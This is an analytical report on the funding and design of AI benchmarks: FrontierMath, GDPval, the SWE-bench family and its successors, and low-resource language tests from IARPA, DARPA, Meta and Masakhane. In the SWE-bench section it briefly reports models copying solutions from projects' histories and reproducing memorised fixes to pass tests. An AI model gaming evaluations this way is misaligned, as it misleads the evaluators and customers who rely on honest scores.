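Epoch had to correct FrontierMath because its answer key had far more errors than Epoch first estimated. At launch, Epoch rechecked a random sample and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

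OpenAI seems to have helped find the errors. According to Sina's news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI's testing found more errors than expected, and Epoch lists a FrontierMath data audit among its paid work for OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI had an interest in a correct answer key, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer if the key is wrong. The corrections also benefited every other developer.

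By September 2026, FrontierMath's Tier 4 was no longer useful for comparing the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, compared with a top score of about 5% in July 2025, and it solved the one problem that no earlier AI system had solved.

Epoch has moved on to problems that no human has solved. Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and OpenAI later paid for work on its verifier. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Epoch AI published in September, describes 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. The problems and code are public, so no company has privileged access.

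Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A benchmark built from unsolved problems may not last much longer than FrontierMath did.

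### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI also paid for GDPval, a test of work that most benchmarks ignore. It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. In another, a service representative at a government agency answers a question about a retirement savings plan.

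OpenAI asks experts to compare a professional's version of each task with an AI system's version and say which they prefer or call it a tie, because a program cannot mark such work against an answer key. In the original study, at least two experts judged each pair. By February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had won 60% of the comparisons and tied another 14%.

OpenAI's money widened coverage with GDPval, which tests work from 44 occupations. The Open Philanthropy grants for tests of professional work had gone mostly to computing jobs. Cost does not explain the difference well, because GDPval's estimated labour cost is close to what Carnegie Mellon received for its web-based tasks, though the true figure is probably higher and grading costs extra. OpenAI sells to employers in many industries, and a test this broad shows them what they might buy.

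That interest also limited the test. Choosing industries by their share of American GDP leaves out unpaid work and the occupations that matter most in other economies, and requiring digital work leaves out most manual jobs. The tasks are also tidier than real ones, because each comes with all the files it needs and the system delivers its work without asking questions or receiving feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore think high scores would show that people can delegate pieces of their jobs to AI, but not that it can take over whole jobs.

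The Remote Labor Index measures similar things but does not come from a company that trains frontier models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. Its tasks are real projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Clients had paid an average of $600 for the projects, and freelancers received an average of $41 for handing over an old work sample.

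| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Built by | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320, mostly research and writing | 240, mostly visual work such as web design and video editing |
| Where tasks come from | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Experts prefer the AI system's work or call it a tie | Experts find the AI system's work at least as good as the freelancer's |
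| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The gap in the last row is probably due mostly to the difficulty of the work, not to developers writing tests that flatter their products. The freelance projects take four times as long and call for images, sound and 3D models, which AI systems handled worse than text. The first trials of the Remote Labor Index also allowed only an hour per task, on computers without much of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI extended the time and installed more software.

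The Remote Labor Index also favors work that is easy to score. It includes only projects whose results a judge could assess by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of design and little other remote work.

The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index when Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic did not build the index, but it chose to publicise a test on which its new model scored nearly twice as high as OpenAI's.

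### What companies choose to announce

Companies influence which tests count by choosing which results to publish, even when they have paid for none of the tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their press releases and blog posts for 139 model releases in 2025. The 231 benchmarks came increasingly from industry. Overall, 43.9% of their authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, industry's share was 64.5%.

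These are shares of authors, so a benchmark with fifty authors counts ten times as much as one with five, and "industry" includes companies that do not train models. By a narrower count, a developer that reported a score had wholly or partly created the benchmark in 36 of the 231 cases. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks. More than half of the 36 came out in 2025, so the practice seems to be growing, but most of the highlighted benchmarks still came from someone else.

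AIME 2025 was the most popular benchmark, appearing in 46.8% of the releases analysed. It is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and nobody funded it as a test of AI. Developers made it a standard AI benchmark by quoting their scores on it. After that, a rival that left out its score might seem to be hiding something.

Most benchmarks (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release, so a buyer can rarely compare two companies' models on the same test. Developers also describe the same test differently to suit the announcement. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that mentioned it presented it as a programming test. Others offered it as evidence of "reasoning", and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

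Reported flaws in a test have little effect on its popularity. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported errors in its biology and chemistry questions.

Companies can also highlight their successes within a single subject. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the model's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and called it state-of-the-art in software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises an index that combines many benchmarks, in which GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Both claims about software engineering can be accurate, because the ranking depends on which tests are included.

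Epoch AI's work on the Erdős problems illustrates how much an announcement can leave out. Besides the official run, its researchers made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra and larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, the model solved five of the 68 problems. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. A company that published only the five proofs would have made the same experiment look far more impressive. Epoch AI complains that companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their best mathematical results, including which problems they tried and what they spent.

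None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements tests for bias, resistance to malicious instructions or any other aspect of safety. The companies may still have run such tests, since developers usually put the results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues did not examine. But customers and journalists are more likely to read a launch announcement than a system card, and a researcher who wants a benchmark to become famous has little reason to write one that companies will leave out of their announcements.

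### How much is due to easy scoring

Baack and colleagues report that mathematics accounts for 41.7% of the competencies tested by the 15 most popular benchmarks. They gave these benchmarks 24 category labels in total, ten of them for mathematics, so the figure is not a share of the results that companies highlighted or of the 231 benchmarks. One of the ten mathematics labels went to GPQA Diamond, although the paper's breakdown of that benchmark's questions lists only chemistry, physics and biology.

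Four of the 15 benchmarks test only mathematics, and three test programming. Based on the paper's counts by year of publication, about 51 of all 231 benchmarks, or 22%, test mathematics at least in part, roughly twice as many as test programming. Mathematics is still the most common subject, but by a smaller margin than the 41.7% figure suggests.

The four purely mathematical benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and MATH) consist of competition problems, whose answers a program can check. Baack and colleagues see the ready supply of such problems as one reason mathematics testing is so standardised. Epoch also gave automatic checking as a reason for choosing mathematics when it launched FrontierMath. Chinese and Western developers ranked AIME 2025 equally high, though they have different investors and customers. Maths benchmarks have also attracted money from an investor, a developer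 and philanthropies, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath. Because funders with such different aims support mathematics, features of the subject itself are probably part of the reason.

Mathematics is often easy to score only because someone has paid to make it so. FrontierMath's writers had to turn research questions into problems with a single checkable answer, and its errors show how often this went wrong. A checkable answer may also measure less than the writer wanted. Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote Tier 4 problems, found that models had solved two of them through valid but unintended numerical shortcuts. Proofs are closer to what mathematicians produce, but they take a lot of work to check. When an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points, its written proof took 18 pages, while the computer-checkable version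 in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines of code.

Ease of scoring also does not explain some choices developers made. OpenAI paid for GDPval even though experts have to grade it by hand. Companies left bias tests out of their announcements even though the British institute's career-advice experiment showed that a program can score some of them.

The clearest sign of developers' influence is that, during 2025, mathematics and programming tests appeared in a shrinking share of announcements, while tests of agents, such as planning and the use of several tools, became steadily more common. Agent tests cost far more to run and are harder to mark than a school competition, so a preference for easy scoring would have had the opposite effect. Companies were starting to sell agents, and high scores on the old maths tests no longer distinguished one model from another. The announcements do not show which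 reason mattered more.

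## Commercial demand: why coding is the most tested kind of work

Programming has far more tests for AI agents than any other kind of paid work. Companies that sell AI models, coding tools or training data now build many of these tests. SWE-bench began as a university project at Princeton and Chicago, but companies later took over much of the work of improving and replacing it.

### How a bug fix becomes a test

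Many programmers share their code on GitHub, a website that stores each project's files and the history of changes to them. A user who finds a bug can report it there in a post called an issue. Someone who fixes the bug submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Careful programmers also add automatic tests, short programs that fail if the bug comes back.

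Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

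In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. A program then runs tests that the model never sees. To get credit, the edited code has to pass the tests for the bug and further tests, a median of 51 per task, that check whether everything that worked before still works. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

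Convenience is a good explanation for why the first version of SWE-bench tested programming. Jimenez and colleagues chose it partly because a good benchmark needs problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to verify. GitHub's users had also produced the questions, the answers and a way to check them for free, in the course of their ordinary work. Few other professions publish so much of their work, and fewer still publish a way to check it.

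### Who paid for each version

The 2023 SWE-bench paper acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation and a research award from Oracle. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Princeton group came later. The benchmark's website now acknowledges six institutions: Open Philanthropy, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the cloud-computing company Modal, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic. All except Open Philanthropy have a commercial interest in AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that the benchmark ranks. The site gives no dates or amounts, so the list doesn't show who paid for which version.

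OpenAI paid for SWE-bench Verified, the most influential version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, after its staff noticed that some of the original tasks were nearly impossible. In one task, the model must fix a function that ignores a setting the user has chosen. The hidden test passes only if the corrected code displays a particular warning, word for word, but the bug report given to the model never mentions that warning.

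OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI gave safety as its reason. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, the company treated the ability to do software engineering without help as a sign of risk from autonomous models, and a test full of impossible tasks would understate that ability. METR times software tasks because of a similar worry. So some funding for coding tests comes from concern about AI's dangers, rather than from sales or ease of scoring.

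The new version also helped OpenAI's image, since GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2%. OpenAI showed that scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, which supports its claim that it had removed broken tasks and not merely hard ones. More accurate scores would have served both safety and sales, so we can't tell from the announcement which mattered more to OpenAI.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard feature of model launches, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found 59.4% of them seriously flawed. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model could hardly score much above 84% without cheating, and the record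 at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. With some prompting, GPT-5.2 described the original fix for one problem almost exactly, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

OpenAI told other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark Scale AI built. According to the website devtake, Scale AI kept 858 of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks hidden to limit leaks, and will eventually have to pay to replace them or hand the job to someone else.

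The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. If so, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass. Others required details missing from the instructions, which a model could only guess or remember.

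OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

### What replaced SWE-bench

OpenAI now wanted experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing AI, rather than relying on old bug fixes. Several groups have done this, including Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks for its *Introducing FrontierCode*, spending over 40 hours on each, so a hundred tasks would take more than 4,000 hours of expert work.

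FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept the agent's code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests are only part of the marking. The maintainers also write criteria, such as whether the change is tidy and follows the project's conventions.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) addresses leaks by using private code licensed from businesses. The tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, solving 38.8%. There are only ten tasks, so the ranking could easily change with a different ten.

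*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects, and gives partial credit. Pigott kept 76 of the tasks private. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 67.3% and 63.7%, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five attempts.

By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* was ranking coding agents on three tests: FrontierCode; SWE-Atlas, a set of technical questions from Scale AI; and Terminal-Bench, from the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computing research. The table lists them alongside the tests they replaced and the other new ones.

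| Test | Who built it | Tasks | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Princeton and Chicago researchers | 2,294 | Bug fixes from public Python projects |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers | 500 | SWE-bench tasks that developers had checked |
| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | 731 public | Longer tasks from public and private projects |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | 132 in Artificial Analysis's version | Tasks and marking criteria from maintainers |
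| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Laude Institute | 66 | Jobs that an agent does by typing commands |
| SWE-Atlas | Scale AI | 124 | Technical questions |
| Real-SWE | Specific Labs | 10 | Private code from businesses |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Pigott | 100 | Change requests from practising engineers |

Companies built at least five of these eight tests. A company that sells a coding agent, such as Cognition, has a commercial interest in the results of the test it writes. Artificial Analysis, which doesn't sell a coding agent, reduces this problem by running Cognition's FrontierCode itself, but Cognition still chose the tasks.

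### Why companies want coding tests

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that customers choose tools by the coding scores that AI companies advertise. Ganhotra thinks many leaderboards don't deserve this trust. A trustworthy one would publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

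AI developers were visibly competing for programmers' business by the end of 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI seemed to hope that GPT-5.2 would persuade customers to return to its models for coding. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 had a separate section on coding. The results highlighted by The Next Web (2026) included a rise from 37.3% to 57.9% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. These reports do not show how much of the developers' income comes from programmers.

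Developers can also use coding tests to train the model. If a program can mark a task, a developer can have a model attempt it many times, run the tests, and adjust the model to make the passing attempts more likely. This training costs much more when an expert has to read the results.

Along with SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 similar tasks from 37 other projects and used many of them to train two models. In 2025 the SWE-bench team released SWE-smith, which it advertised as a way to train coding agents. Training uses like these make it harder to separate commercial demand from ease of scoring, because easy scoring is part of what makes coding tasks worth paying for.

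Data vendors have a related interest. Scale AI sells training data to the developers whose models it tests, and a benchmark that shows where those models fail may show developers what they need to buy. Vendors might also benefit from research they support in other ways. Esposito and Zhang use records of more than a thousand professionals on micro1, a company that supplies expert labour for AI training and evaluation, to show that expert judgment is scarce and expensive. The records are relevant evidence, but micro1 would also benefit if funders accepted the conclusion.

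SWE-bench Verified fits Esposito and Zhang's prediction of too little spending on benchmark upkeep. Developers quoted its scores for 18 months before OpenAI announced how many of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI eventually paid for the audit and later paid to audit a rival company's test, so private money can support upkeep when one company relies heavily on the result.

### Matching benchmarks to jobs

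*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) examines how well 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, reflect the work people do. It matches the tasks to O*NET, a US government database that describes the duties of 1,016 occupations in 23 broad fields, and compares the results with official figures on employment and pay.

Of the 72,342 tasks, 68% come from three benchmarks that contain many similar tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled the large benchmarks in small batches, stopping when new batches added few new occupations or skills, which left 10,288 tasks. They gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and a list of fields and occupations, and asked it to pick all that applied. They did the same with a list of skills, such as getting information or dealing with other people.

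GPT-5 found a valid field for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. Wang and colleagues then had people check some of its choices. According to the main text, two people and the model agreed on 90.9% of fields and 89.3% of skills across 90 tasks. An appendix describes a different check, with three graduate students and 20 tasks from each benchmark, and reports 92% and 93%. The paper doesn't explain why the two descriptions differ, but both checks suggest that the matching is good enough to show large gaps.

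Some disagreements came from vague instructions. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as computing. The researchers also shuffled the order of the sampled tasks 500 times, and their rule for when to stop sampling gave stable results.

Computing and mathematics employ 7.6% of American workers but dominate the benchmark tasks. Three other fields get very little attention, although the study classes most of their work as digital:

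| Field | Share of work classed as digital | Share of matched examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

The shares are out of 19,179 examples, almost twice the number of tasks in the sample, presumably because one task can match several fields. More than three-quarters of the tasks matched at least two fields. A programming task that involves a budget might count towards both computing and finance, so the figures for other fields may include a lot of programming.

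The digital shares are probably too high. Wang and colleagues asked a Claude model to label every duty in O*NET as digital or physical, with no third option for dealing with people, so it had to put a manager's staff meeting or a lawyer's court appearance under one of the two. If it often chose "digital", the study overstates how much of this work an agent could do at a computer. But even if only half of managers' work is digital, 1.4% is a small share.

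The study covers only tests in which an agent takes several steps in an environment such as a website or a computer desktop. It leaves out single-question tests such as LegalBench, which Open Philanthropy had also excluded from its 2023 call. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the neglected fields have good single-question tests. The gap is therefore larger in tests of whether an agent can do a lawyer's or manager's work than in tests of what a model knows about law.

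A benchmark can cover many fields if its funder wants it to. OpenAI's GDPval, with only 220 tasks in the study's sample, covers 11 of the 23 fields, while SWE-bench covers three with 300 tasks. All 43 benchmarks together cover 13.

### Commercial demand or ease of scoring?

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", arguing that researchers favour fields in which they can describe a task clearly in writing and verify the result easily. They did not examine who paid for the 43 benchmarks, so their data cannot rule out commercial demand as a cause, since it would also produce many coding tests.

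Commercial demand explains recent spending on coding tests much better than convenience does. Companies spent more after OpenAI's audits showed how hard it is to score code fairly, whereas interest should have fallen if convenience were the main reason for testing code. Cognition paid for weeks of expert time per batch of tasks and for marking that goes beyond running tests, and Specific Labs licensed private code. Newer tests also cover more programming languages, with 11 in ExpertCrowd-SWE compared with only Python in SWE-bench, although Python tasks were the easiest to collect.

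But convenience also matters. A program can check most of the marking criteria in ExpertCrowd-SWE, and FrontierCode still relies partly on automatic tests. Familiarity probably plays a part too, because the people who build AI benchmarks are mostly programmers, and it is easier to write a test of one's own job.

Another way to compare the explanations is to look for office work that is easy to score. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) examined 2,058 duties in management, business and finance, and computing. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what an exam on each duty would require, and kept the duties that a model could be tested on with only text and data. They then had language models write the exams, answer keys and marking programs.

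By this measure, management is easier to test than computing. Of 868 management duties, 60 (6.9%) qualified, compared with 21 of 545 (3.9%) in computing and 68 of 691 (9.8%) in business and finance. If easy marking were enough to attract tests, we would expect researchers to have written many tests of management and accounting work.

But this comparison is weaker evidence against the convenience explanation than it seems. Most computing duties failed to qualify because they need tools, such as a program that runs code, which an agent benchmark can provide cheaply. The exams may also measure little of the real job. Models averaged 98.1% on helping with an annual budget but 12.9% on calculating revenue and expenses, which suggests that some exams rewarded sensible-sounding advice. The study therefore shows that researchers could cheaply test small parts of a manager's work, but not that they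 could cheaply test the whole job.

Commercial demand does not easily explain why none of the 43 benchmarks is mainly about law. Legal work is valuable and involves a lot of reading and writing, which language models do well. Lawyers also buy AI tools. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the head of applied research at Harvey, which sells such tools, praises the model's performance in Harvey's own early tests on complex legal tasks.

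Companies may keep legal tests private, but that can't fully explain why law lacks the large public set of tests that coding has, because companies have private coding tests too. The same launch page quotes the trading firm Jane Street on its internal coding benchmarks.

The difference between coding and legal work probably lies in the raw material for tests. SWE-bench drew thousands of problems from a public website, with solutions and tests attached. Lawyers must keep their clients' files confidential, and no program can check whether a contract clause will protect the client. Money can solve part of this problem, as Specific Labs showed when it licensed private code. The gap in legal testing suggests that demand produces many public tests only where someone's earlier work has made the first ones cheap to build.

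AI systems that do management work have fewer obvious buyers. Managers' pay makes the field economically important, but a company's spending on managers doesn't show what it would pay for an AI system to do their work. It is also unclear how to score a manager's work. Wang and colleagues mention ambiguous goals and results that depend on a long chain of earlier steps. For example, a decision to close a factory might look good after a month and bad after three years.

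OpenAI paid experts to grade GDPval, but expert judges are too expensive for the many thousands of attempts that training requires. A legal or management test therefore mostly gives its funder a score, while a coding test can also be used to improve the model. This would explain why companies keep spending on coding tests even when they are hard to score fairly. If this explanation is right and AI models become reliable judges of legal and management work, developers should start paying for many more tests in those fields, even if customer demand stays the same.

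## Languages with little data: who has paid for tests outside English

Legal and management work have few tests partly because they are hard to mark. Most of the world's languages also have few tests, even though a program can check the answer to a maths problem in Swahili exactly as it does in English. People who speak low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few datasets, rarely pay for AI tests. American intelligence and defence agencies paid for them in the 2010s, followed by Meta and, more recently, a mixture of foundations, companies and governments, all for their own reasons.

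### Searching recorded speech for analysts

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, launched its Babel programme to let analysts search huge quantities of recorded speech in any language. Most speech recognition systems were designed for English. They worked much worse in other languages, and adapting them often took years. IARPA wanted this to take no more than a week.

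The task was keyword search, in which an analyst enters a word and the system finds the places in the recordings where someone says it. Rubino explains the scoring in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*. For each keyword, a system gained credit for correct finds and lost it for misses and false alarms. Its score was the average over all keywords, so a rare word counted as much as a common one.

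Babel used a "surprise language" for its main tests so that contractors could not do well by tuning their systems to languages they knew in advance. *Overview of the NIST Open Keyword Search 2013 Evaluation Workshop* (Fiscus and Chen, 2013) describes the first of these tests. Four contractor teams practised on four languages for 15 months, and then learned that the test would be in Vietnamese. They had four weeks to build a system and, once they received the keywords, one more week to return results. NIST ran the test and let any research group enter. Later tests used Tamil in 2014 and Swahili in 2015 (NIST, *Open Keyword Search Evaluation*, 2013). Ten groups from around the world took part in the 2016 test, which was in Georgian. *The Kaldi OpenKWS System* (Trmal, Wiesner and colleagues, 2017) describes the series as the de facto benchmark for this kind of search.

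IARPA paid for the data as well as the tests. Its contractors recorded natural conversations in the countries concerned and transcribed them, giving the teams 40 to 80 hours of transcribed speech per language. IARPA chose languages that differed in their sounds, grammar and spelling, but it also considered the number of native speakers, the quality of phone connections and whether collectors could work safely. It strongly preferred languages that nobody on the teams spoke.

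In 2017 IARPA started a successor called MATERIAL. Its systems took a question in English, found relevant documents and recordings in a language such as Somali, and summarised them in English. English speakers recruited online then judged from the summaries whether the documents were relevant. A good score showed that an English-speaking analyst could find information in Somali, but not that a Somali speaker could get a useful answer from the system.

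### A new language in 24 hours

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, started a similar programme called LORELEI. DARPA's *LORELEI* explains that the government often works in places whose languages have no language technology. Building it could take years and tens of millions of dollars per language, mostly to translate or transcribe training material, and nobody could predict which of the world's 7,000 or more languages would be needed next. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, for example, relief workers urgently needed to process information in Haitian Creole.

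The LORELEI tests imitated such an emergency. Research teams found out which language they would work on only when the test began (Tzoukermann, Christianson and colleagues, 2021, *Advances in Low-Resource and Endangered Languages*). They submitted results after 24 hours and after a week, and in the first two years also after a month. They had little or no training data, but they could consult a native speaker for a limited time.

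The systems had to translate texts into English, find the names in them, and fill in a "situation frame", a short record of who needed what, where and how urgently. *Basic Language Resources for 31 Languages (Plus English)* (Tracey and Strassel, 2020) gives the example of a news report that a landslide had flattened a village in the Philippines. The correct frame lists shelter and infrastructure as the needs, names the village, and rates the severity as high.

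Between 2016 and 2019 the surprise languages were Uyghur, Tigrinya, Oromo, Kinyarwanda, Sinhala, Odia and Ilocano. In the last test, on Odia and Ilocano, systems recognised names almost as well as they did in English, and they did 85% as well on situation frames. These results compare the systems with their own performance in English, not with the best English tools of the time. Situation frames were also hard to score reliably. In the first year, human annotators agreed with each other less than 60% of the time, so the organisers began scoring systems against several people's answers.

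LORELEI researchers also took part in disaster exercises in the Balkans. In Montenegro in 2019, participants posted 811 simulated social media messages, 332 of which described a need. The system detected 72% of the needs, and about 60% of its detections were correct.

### After the programmes ended

According to *Overview of the DARPA LORELEI Program*, DARPA first planned the LORELEI tests only for its own contractors, but later agreed with NIST to open them to all researchers. NIST also ran a smaller public test for each year of the MATERIAL programme. Both series of public tests were short, and both were by-products of programmes that served the government.

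| Programme | Funder | What the open tests measured | Years of open tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babel | IARPA | Finding words in recorded speech | 2013–2016 |
| LORELEI | DARPA | Translation, names and disaster needs | 2016–2019 |
| MATERIAL | IARPA | Finding documents, then speech recognition | 2019–2021 |

The last test in NIST's *OpenASR Challenge*, in November 2021, covered 15 languages, including Guarani, Mongolian and Pashto. NIST no longer updates its page on the LORELEI tests, *LoReHLT Evaluations*.

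The data have lasted longer than the tests. IARPA and the Linguistic Data Consortium, a data library at the University of Pennsylvania, distribute Babel's material for 26 languages. In June 2026 the consortium published *LORELEI Multiway Translated Text* (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 100,000 words of English text that it had translated into 24 languages between 2016 and 2019. But researchers can't reuse a surprise language once everyone knows what it is, and a stored dataset produces scores only if someone runs new systems on it.

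The end of government money may not be the only reason the tests stopped. Babel's teams had shown that they could build an effective search system in a week, so IARPA had less to learn from repeating the exercise. Large models trained on web text in hundreds of languages also made it less urgent to build a separate system for each language.

### Meta's translation test

Meta owns Facebook and WhatsApp, whose users write in many languages, so it has a commercial interest in translation between those languages. The intelligence and defence programmes, by contrast, mainly needed translation into English. Meta's FLORES benchmarks consist of English sentences and their professional translations into other languages, and FLORES-200 covers about 200 languages. Because every language has the same sentences, researchers can test translation between any two.

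Other researchers have built tests on top of FLORES at much lower cost than starting from scratch. SIB-200 tests whether a model can identify the topic of a sentence, and Belebele tests whether it can answer questions about short passages in 122 languages. However, errors in Meta's translations carry over into these tests. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores of AI translation into Yoruba to known problems with FLORES, which researchers have also found in datasets derived from it.

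Meta's choice of languages has also influenced plans for safety tests. Azime and colleagues sorted African languages by their readiness for AI safety benchmarks. They put every language missing from FLORES-200 in the lowest category, except Nigerian Pidgin, which has very many speakers, because there was no standard test for comparing the missing languages with others. FLORES-200 includes 57 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, so Meta's selection removed most of the rest from consideration.

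Azime and colleagues ranked the remaining 58 languages by the amount of web text, the quality of AI translation, the number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. They rated 15 "fully ready" (including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic), 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging". The ranking is practical because researchers often make safety tests by machine-translating existing ones, which works badly when the translation is poor. But the languages in which models perform worst rank last, and their speakers may have the most to gain from a test.

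### Who pays for African benchmarks

Azime and colleagues wrote their report for Masakhane, a research network that builds datasets and tests for African languages. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, funded the report with a grant. The network's best-known test is *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024). The Lacuna Fund paid for it, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charity Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre, a government body. Oracle and the AI company Cohere provided computing credits, and OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models. Like METR, Masakhane relied on developers for access to the systems it tested.

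IrokoBench covers 17 African languages. Professionals translated parts of three English tests into each language, all of which a program can mark: grade-school maths problems, questions from MMLU, and sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

Adelani and colleagues paid $549.78 for 1,020 translated sentence pairs in South Africa and $355.86 in Nigeria, or about 54 and 35 cents per pair. At the South African price, the pairs for all 15 languages that needed them would cost about $8,200. This estimate excludes the cost of coordinators, reviewing and the other two tests, but it is less than 3% of the smallest grant that Open Philanthropy offered for a benchmark of AI agents in 2023.

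### How large the gap is

The best model on IrokoBench, GPT-4o, averaged 59.0% in African languages, compared with 86.9% in English and 78.1% in French. On the MMLU questions, it scored 77.4% in Swahili but 33.6% in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. Random guessing would score about 25%.

Azime and colleagues compared later models on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages.

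| Test | Model | English | Average for African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IrokoBench | GPT-4o | 86.9 | 59.0 |
| AfroBench-Lite | Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 |
| AfroBench-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 |
| AfroBench-Lite | GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 |

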